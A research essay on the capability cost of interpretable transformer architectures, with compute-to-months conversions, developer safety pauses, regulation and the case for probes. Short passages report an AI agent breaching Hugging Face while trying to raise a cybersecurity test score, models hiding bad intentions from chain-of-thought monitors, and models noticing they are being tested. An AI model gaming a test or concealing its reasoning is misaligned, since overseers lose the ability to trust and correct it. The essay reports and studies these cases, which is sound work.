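These figures are illustrations, and three checks show how far off they can be. The most favourable comes from *Training nGPT* (2026), which studies a transformer variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. It compared two activation functions in models with up to 30 billion parameters and estimated that a 1% difference in loss was worth 20 to 25% in training speed, while the formula gives 18%. The gap between the two functions also grew with model size, so a penalty that is small in a small model may not stay small.

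The formula does worse on bilinear layers. It predicts that the bilinear model needs 22% more training, but Pearce and colleagues measured 6%.

For attention-only models, the formula gives a multiplier of 10, about five times the multiplier of about two found in the comparison at equal parameters. The formula is off because the standard models of Ndubuaku and colleagues improved much faster with compute than it assumes. Going from four layers to nine doubled the compute and lowered the loss from 2.065 to 1.806 nats, a drop of 13% where the formula predicts 4%. The loss kept falling at the same rate from nine layers to 20, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.20. With that exponent, the gap at equal compute converts to a multiplier of 1.146^5, or about 2, which agrees with the comparison at equal parameters. All these models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for their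 size, so extra parameters were unusually valuable. A developer who divided compute better between parameters and text would get a different exponent and perhaps a different gap.

Using a power law without a floor adds further uncertainty. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, which levels off at 2.365 nats, a 7.9% higher loss corresponds to a factor of 2.9 if the standard model is 0.57 nats above the floor, and a factor of 9 if it is 0.20 nats above. The statistical uncertainty in the exponent matters much less, since its 90% range only moves the 3.6 in the table to between 3.4 and 3.7.

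The floor also depends on the text. Madsen and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.86 nats for web pages, but the bilinear model's loss on children's stories was 1.34 nats. A 1% gap on web pages is therefore not comparable to a 1% gap on children's stories.

Some of the inputs are also unreliable. Kerce and Fox report a loss of 2.48 nats for six heads with scalar mixing in one table and 2.84 in another, although the two models have the same vocabulary, almost the same width, and the same number of passes through the data. They don't explain the 0.36-nat difference, which is six times the 0.06 nats that their 2.5% figure is based on.

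### Rudin's case against a necessary cost

The best-known argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy comes from Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A data set usually allows many different models that predict about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if there are enough of these models, at least one is likely to be understandable, so developers should look for it before settling for an opaque one.

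Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but a short list of rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin also cites an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and performs about as well as an ordinary network.

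The first example is hard to apply to language. Criminal records come in tables whose columns already have meanings, and new arrests are hard to predict, so a complicated model can do little better than a simple one. In 2023, Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued that such noise is one reason simple models do well. Language models start from tokens that have no single meaning, and their loss keeps falling as they grow.

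The image classifier is a closer match, because its network also has to learn its own features. But only its comparison with examples is readable, and the network underneath is opaque, much like the network under Steerling-8B's concept layer.

Language modelling does have a Rashomon effect. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained three attention-only models from different random starts, and their losses differed by only a few thousandths of a nat. But equally good models could all be equally hard to read, even if they have exact decompositions. The attention-only equivalents that Huben and Morris constructed can be decomposed exactly, but they need so many heads that they are no easier to understand.

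Rudin's argument is also about the accuracy of the finished model, not the effort of finding it. Rudin warns that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, as the ParityTransformer did. It matched the dense model's loss, so its structure did not make it less capable at that scale, but training it took about eight times as much compute. Rudin could be right that good interpretable language models exist, even if they are expensive to train.

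The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues lists a trade-off for every family of designs it covers. For example, networks with transparent functions lose expressive power and train less efficiently, and concept models incur an "alignment tax" because human concepts may not be the most useful ones for prediction. The survey nevertheless cites Rudin in support of the view that interpretability and performance need not conflict.

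### The case from computation in superposition

Theoretical work on superposition gives a reason to expect some loss of capability. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network that computes the absolute values of features while they overlap, though most of the paper is about storing and recovering overlapping features. Later researchers worked out how much a network can gain by computing this way.

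In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied a layer that receives *m* on-or-off features and must compute, for every pair, whether both are on. With one neuron per pair, this takes about *m*²/2 neurons. They constructed a layer whose neuron count grows roughly as *m*^(2/3), provided that few features are on at once and small errors are acceptable. For 1,000 features, the first method needs 499,500 neurons and the second on the order of 100, before constant and logarithmic factors that could raise the second figure considerably. They also showed that a deep network with layers of width *d* can simulate a sparse circuit about *d*^1.5 wide.

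Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves a limit on these savings for tasks like checking a particular list of pairs instead of all possible pairs. A network needs at least about √(*m* log *m*) neurons to check *m* pairs, and their construction uses about √*m* × log *m*. Mack and colleagues summarise this by saying that a dense MLP of width *d* can compute with up to about *d*² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the constants are one and the logarithms are base 2, a million pairs need at least roughly 4,500 neurons and the construction uses roughly 20,000, compared with a million if each pair has its own neuron.

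A design that forbids overlap may therefore need much wider layers. But Adler and Shavit also proved that the compact network needs at least about *m* log *m* parameters. The network with one neuron per pair needs only two nonzero input weights per neuron, or 2 million in all. So superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the number of nonzero weights, and how much that helps depends on the hardware. A chip that multiplies whole matrices must process all the zeros in the wide network, while an ideal chip for sparse matrices would skip them.

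This suggests that much of the extra compute weight-sparse models need is due to current chips rather than interpretability itself, which fits with how much of their compute is spent multiplying by zero. The theory can't be used to estimate how much, because it covers idealised tasks with known answers and leaves out the work of finding which weights should be nonzero during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also suspect that a little superposition, across groups of a few nodes, might be fundamentally useful. That would explain why some concepts in their sparse models remain spread over nodes that also have other functions.

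### Tuning, hardware and skills

Standard transformers have benefited from years of tuning, which can make a new design look worse than it is. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs attributes the poor results of the smaller tensor models to this difference in tuning. Careless tuning can also exaggerate a new design's performance.

In tests by Ndubuaku and colleagues, the measured penalty for using only attention depended on the learning rate and the training algorithm. With AdamW, a widely used algorithm, they first tried three learning rates for each design. At the best of these, the standard model led the attention-only model by 0.037 nats after 5 billion tokens. Both designs had done best at the highest rate, so the researchers tried higher ones. The standard model kept improving while the attention-only model got worse, which widened the gap to 0.068 nats.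 The first three rates had therefore shown only about half the penalty. With Muon, a newer algorithm, the gap was 0.029 nats. By 30 billion tokens the choice of algorithm no longer mattered much, but many interpretability experiments are shorter than that.

Better chips might greatly reduce the overhead of sparse weights, but they would do little for the ParityTransformer. Even if its bottleneck took no time, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would still need 6.7 times as many training tokens as the dense model.

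Models with equal loss can also differ in skill. The larger standard models of Ndubuaku and colleagues were much better at predicting unseen text from their training source, but slightly worse at the science questions in SciQ, where accuracy fell from 66.1% with four layers to 63.4% with nine and 63.0% with 20. The 20-layer model had the lowest loss of all, yet it assigned the lowest probability to the right word on LAMBADA. These models are small and trained mostly on synthetic text, so the effect may be weaker in other models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models had difficulty with mostly the same tokens, which suggests that models with similar losses make similar mistakes, at least on Python code.

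None of the figures in the first table measures whether a model can complete a long task as an agent. Such tasks need many correct steps in a row, so a small weakness could matter more there than in an average over tokens. A model with a 99.5% chance of success at each step completes 61% of 100-step tasks, while a model with a 99% chance completes 37%. Nobody has measured how a 2.5% higher loss changes the chance of success at each step.

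Interpretability has no common scale. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count the connections in a circuit, Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a logit that comes from concepts, and Mack and colleagues use tests designed for SAEs. A circuit with nine connections cannot be compared with a concept contribution of 0.876, so we cannot compare the designs by how much capability each loses per unit of interpretability.

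### Do the cheaper designs explain less?

By a rough comparison, exactness alone reduces capability only slightly. Bilinear MLPs and the removal of LayerNorm each make a previously inexact calculation exact, with multipliers of no more than about 1.4 by the conversion above. Neither stops the model from superimposing its features, so the theory of computation in superposition gives no reason to expect a large penalty. But the reader still has to interpret hundreds of numbers per eigenvector, or neurons that mix several concepts.

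Designs that keep sums short lose by far the most capability of any in the table. The ParityTransformer allows 48 features into each MLP, and the weight-sparse models give each neuron only a few connections. Both limits restrict superposition directly. The same trade-off appears within a single design, where setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss.

Steerling-8B limits its loss of capability in another way. Its sum has at most 160 concepts but covers only the last step. A residual carries whatever the concepts miss. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe such side channels as trading some of the explanation's fidelity for capability. This matches what Guide Labs found when it trained models without a side channel.

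Mixtures of experts and bilinear layers both came out of work on performance. Noam Shazeer compared bilinear layers with other gated layers in 2020 and, as Riggs points out, they beat the original version with a sigmoid gate. Interpretability researchers adopted these designs partly because they already worked well, so it is unsurprising that they lose little capability.

The relationship is not strict, however. In Kerce and Fox's experiments, freezing the token stream made attention easier to trace without increasing the loss. When they raised the number of heads from four to 16 and kept the total width the same, the loss fell from 2.86 to 2.80, and a measure of how differently the heads attend rose from 0.42 to 0.85. More specialised heads may be easier to describe one at a time, but the additional heads also increase the number of routes to the logits, from 25 to 97 in a six-layer model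 with a frozen token stream.

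## Whether AI developers would accept the cost

The researchers who built the most restrictive designs do not expect leading AI companies to use them for their main models. Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, write that weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", meaning those of the best models of the day. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model from scratch or to explain a whole frontier model with their method. Riggs is more hopeful about tensor transformers, which needed only about 4% more data in one small comparison. But Riggs highly doubts that anyone would deploy one at the frontier if they scaled much worse than standard models, for instance by 50%. Riggs also expects that training such a model specifically to be easy to interpret would reduce its capability further.

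Guide Labs denies that developers must trade capability for interpretability. Madsen and colleagues present their scaling study as a challenge to the assumption that interpretability reduces capability. Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, makes the same case in *Interpretable Intelligence*. In the essay, which was revised after the release of Steerling-8B, Adebayo presents the model as proof that capability and understanding "are not at odds".

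In the scaling study, capability and interpretability both improved as the models grew. This doesn't show that the design catches up with ordinary models, because both would also improve in a design that always remained somewhat less capable. Guide Labs' own earlier paper called that gap a "fixed tax". The company also hopes to sell the technology it describes.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have focused mainly on explaining models that already exist. Anthropic tried changing the architecture in 2022, with SoLU. But in a 2025 essay its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the field's history as an attempt to open the "black box" of trained networks and understand all its pieces, and set a goal of tools that reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved further from exactness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes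 the team giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it can measure progress on current models.

### What developers have chosen so far

Expert routing and gated MLPs, two widely adopted changes to the transformer, came from work on efficiency. Routing happens to help attribution a little, while gating makes it harder. Of the steps towards an exact design, making gated MLPs bilinear would lose the least capability, but it achieves little unless attention and normalisation also change.

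More recent changes have made additive attribution harder. The plain residual stream gives every component's output the same weight, so an analyst can split the final vector without knowing anything about the text. DeepSeek's hyper-connections replace the single stream with several that mix at every layer. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has proposed attention residuals, in which each layer receives a softmax-weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum.

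The average is still a sum, so each earlier output's share can be computed exactly for a given run. Suppose three earlier outputs would add 4, 2 and −1 to a neuron's input at full weight, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their shares are 2, 0.6 and −0.2, for a total of 2.4. If the first output drops out of the average, the softmax gives the other two weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the total becomes 0.8. The input falls by 1.6, although the first output's share was 2. In an ordinary transformer, this mismatch arises inside attention and through normalisation. Attention residuals extend it to the connections between layers, which were previously the only part of the network where a component's contribution stayed fixed.

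Moonshot and DeepSeek made these changes to get better models. Neither change rules out interpretability research, and the mixing in DeepSeek's model appears mild in its later layers. But both developers were willing to complicate the additive stream for a gain in performance, even though it was already in place and keeping it required no extra work.

### What they have paid for safety

Developers sometimes accept delays and lost performance for other safety measures. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model. Amodei (2026) announced the decision on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The delay, from November to January, is at least six weeks and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays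 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial". His reason is that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway, which outsiders can't check.

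The delay may also have little effect on what AI can do and when. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which models AI development. The group's median estimate is that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research and development continue during the pause, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress.

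Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company kept this up through the whole period in which AI speeds up its own development, the project's model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A short wait repeated for every model therefore delays progress more than a single longer pause. A less efficient architecture would also set a developer back with every model.

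In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and the model could do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap in its schedule was short, but it lost whatever it had spent on finishing a model it could not sell.

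An earlier pause in training was involuntary. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a breach at the AI company Hugging Face that occurred when an AI agent was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

The closest precedent for an interpretability tax concerns written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can check these steps for signs of misconduct. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore wrote in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that developers may need to accept a "monitorability tax", which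 means not rewarding or punishing the written reasoning even where doing so would improve the model's behaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is more directly relevant to architecture. It asks developers to consider how their decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning, and warns that future designs might reason without words. So researchers at rival companies have been willing to say that developers should give up some performance for oversight. But ordinary models already provide readable reasoning, and developers can keep it by avoiding changes that would undermine it, whereas exact attribution requires a new model.

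### From a compute multiplier to months

These prices come in weeks and the cost of an interpretable design in training compute. One can convert between them because the compute that developers use grows quickly. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models had been growing by a factor of four to five a year. If a design needs M times the usual compute and the compute available grows by a factor of g each year, its developer reaches a given loss later by

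lag in months = 12 × ln M / ln g

With M = 8 (the lower figure for the ParityTransformer) and g = 5, the formula gives 12 × 2.08/1.61, or 15.5 months. The table applies it to several designs.

| Design | Compute multiplier | Lag in months, compute growing fivefold a year | Lag in months, compute growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLPs | 1.06 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
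| Attention-only | 2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Parity bottleneck | 8 to 14 | 16 to 20 | 18 to 23 |
| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 | 34 to 52 | 40 to 60 |

The formula also converts a delay into a multiplier. At fivefold annual growth, a six-week delay corresponds to a multiplier of 5^(6/52), or about 1.2, so bilinear MLPs would cause a shorter delay than the six-week pause Anthropic has already accepted. Removing LayerNorm would cause a somewhat longer one, by the rough conversion behind the figure of 1.4. A multiplier of 1.5 means a three-month delay, which is about the gap between leading US companies, and the gap of 6 to 12 months between US and Chinese models corresponds to multipliers of 2.2 to 5. A US company that built its main model on the ParityTransformer would therefore, at the measured multiplier, fall behind its Chinese competitors as well as its American ones.

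These lags assume that the multipliers, which come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, hold at a larger scale, where some would probably change. Slower growth in compute would lengthen every lag. If compute only doubled each year, the factor of eight would take three years to make up. Better training methods would shorten the lags, as long as they worked equally well for the interpretable design. If they tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, on top of fivefold growth in compute, the 15.5-month lag would fall to about nine months.

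The formula also covers only training. Running a model costs money every time someone uses it, and this cost varies greatly between designs. The ParityTransformer's bottleneck adds fairly little to the time per token, while the penalty for sparse weights is as large in use as in training. A company could wait out a one-off delay, but it would keep paying a higher running cost for every answer.

A lag also matters less if every company has it. If two companies both adopted a design with a multiplier of eight, each would be more than a year behind where it could have been, but neither would be behind the other. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of the Axios report. Each company does better by not slowing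 down, whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer a slower race. The statement asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace.

Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse paper, was among the signatories and, according to Axios, wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. A researcher can therefore be pessimistic about using sparse models at the frontier and still accept a large slowdown, but none of these proposals includes spending the time gained on a less efficient architecture.

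Amodei describes another way a safety practice could spread, called the "Race to the Top". When a company becomes known for a responsible practice, its competitors lose recruits and sometimes customers until they copy it. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for such practices, and that the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is ahead. This could plausibly work for a design that delays a developer by a few weeks, but a delay of more than a year would take away the lead that makes others follow.

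### Uses away from the frontier

An architecture can be useful even if the best general models don't use it. Riggs divides tasks by how much a failure matters. When an AI writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check, a wrong attempt does almost no harm, so a clever but unreliable model is fine. But a self-driving car needs to be right nearly every time. For tasks that need this reliability, developers could train small tensor models from scratch or teach them to imitate larger models. Riggs hopes that profits from reliable specialised systems might draw investment away from general ones.

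Lower general ability matters less in a narrow task, but the task must be simple enough for the smaller model to do well, and the explanation must make the model more reliable. The second requirement is less certain to be met, because researchers have not yet used an exact decomposition of a language model to guarantee anything about its behaviour. A driving system also works with camera images and physical movement, which few of the experiments on these designs have included.

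Guide Labs is testing whether customers will pay. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a chat service that runs on Steerling-8B. The service lists the most active concepts and similar training passages beside each answer, and users can strengthen or suppress a concept. In one demonstration, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the text gender neutral. Plant and Guo say this gives more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring. One rewritten description is weak evidence for that, because a model can avoid the word "he" and still rank men higher.

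In June 2026 Clarity was an invitation-only research preview, and the company was looking for partners who wanted interpretable systems for their own fields. This shows that a product exists, but not yet how large the demand is. The main selling point is control rather than attribution. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced Steerling-8B's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples did. This is a large improvement, but a company that needs a safe chatbot would compare the remaining 29% with the rates of the best ordinary models, which have had far more safety training than those 10,000 examples.

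Gao and colleagues see sparse models mainly as research tools. In a summary posted with the paper, they say their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They suggest that understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could help greatly in developing a general theory of cognition. They also hope that sparse and dense models share basic circuit patterns. If they do, researchers could learn what to look for in a frontier model by studying a smaller, clearer one, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals.

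Even a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would be expensive to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A sparse equivalent would need 100 to 1,000 times as many, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is 400 to 4,000 times the compute used for Steerling-8B. Training methods have improved since 2020, so the real figure should be lower. A large company could afford this, but few others could. The method has also so far been hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

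The circuits would grow too. In a comment on the summary, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits such as the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which must involve far more parts than the handful needed to close a string. Gao and colleagues expect to need automated help with such circuits. They also acknowledge a worse possibility, that capable models do complex things in ways that no simple description fits, in which case a sparse model would be exact but still incomprehensible.

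The last route leaves the frontier model unchanged. A developer could train a sparse counterpart only on texts that matter for safety, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, and connect it to the dense frontier model with bridges, which translate between the two. Training on less text would save much of the compute. Gao and colleagues think the result could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

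Developers would give up the least with this option, because the product loses no capability and the extra compute goes into a separate study. It is also the least developed option, with only two small demonstrations. A sparse model trained only on examples of deception would learn from only the kinds its developers thought to collect, and a dense model might deceive in another way. The bridges also reintroduce approximation, because they translate the dense model's vectors imperfectly.

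### What the law asks for

A law requiring exact attribution could make all competitors accept the same loss of capability, but current rules don't require anything close to it. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and education. Developers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

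An exact sum over named concepts might help a company comply with the Act, but so might clear instructions, test results and a plain account of which information affected the output. The Act does not prescribe an architecture or limit approximation error. For general-purpose models, it mainly requires documentation and, for the most capable ones, evaluation and the reduction of serious risks.

Amodei has outlined five elements for a US federal law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, supports the first three as they stand. The risk assessments would cover alignment and monitoring, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

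None of the five elements requires a company to build its models differently, but they could indirectly create demand for architectures built for exact attribution. If a regulator refused to accept a model until its developer could explain a certain behaviour, and no tool for finished models could explain it, the developer would have reason to adopt such an architecture, even at a loss of capability, to be allowed to sell. This depends on regulators setting such a standard, and they are more likely to rely on the companies' own tests and monitors.

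### The case for explaining finished models

Another reason for developers to reject a loss of capability is that they may not need exact attribution. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for judging methods by how well they do on measurable tasks linked to a safety goal. In one of Nanda's examples, an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model realised it was being tested, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's team advises starting with the simplest techniques, such as prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

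In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also said he had become "a big convert to probes". A linear probe needs only one weight for each entry of a vector, plus a constant, and it leaves the model unchanged. Nanda does not expect probes to be enough on their own, and wants a portfolio of imperfect methods that each add some confidence.

A redesigned model has to compete with an ordinary model combined with probes, tests and monitoring. If the redesign costs eight times as much, a developer could use the same money to train a much better ordinary model, or keep the same model and spend the difference on those tools. The redesigned model would need many of them anyway, as Steerling-8B does for the layers below its concepts.

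Adebayo answers that tools applied afterwards can produce convincing results whether or not the model has the structure they assume. In a test the essay describes, researchers randomised the last layer of an image classifier and then applied 15 methods that highlight the parts of a picture the output is most sensitive to. The methods still produced plausible-looking explanations of a model that no longer worked. The direct shares of a logit don't have this fault, because replacing the unembedding column with random numbers changes every share.

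The criticism applies less to probes and steering. Researchers can compare a probe's answers with known cases and check whether a steering vector changes the behaviour, but a highlighted picture gives them no prediction to test. Nanda's team turned to measurable tasks partly for this reason.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, raises a different objection, to the measuring itself. It argues that research that seeks understanding carries extra burdens and then has to beat methods that carry none. The work that survives is whatever scores well, which may not be what explains the model. This problem is worse for new architectures, which must make up for a loss of capability before anyone gives them credit for being interpretable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* treats the dispute as part of a wider one between pragmatic research and the ambition to understand networks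 completely from the bottom up, and argues that both sides are right about something important.

Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect, so researchers cannot train one for a behaviour nobody has imagined. Better scores on known tasks would not reveal this limit. If a model had few enough connections, researchers could in principle read it without knowing what to look for. So far this is mostly a hope, since Gao and colleagues still needed tasks to find their circuits.

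Researchers would learn more about the value of these designs from a direct contest than from further measuring how much capability they lose. They could plant a hidden fault in an ordinary model and in an interpretable one trained with equal compute, then give two teams the same time to find it, each with the best tools for its model. The backdoor experiment with tensor similarity is the closest to such a contest, but it involved only a one-layer image network.
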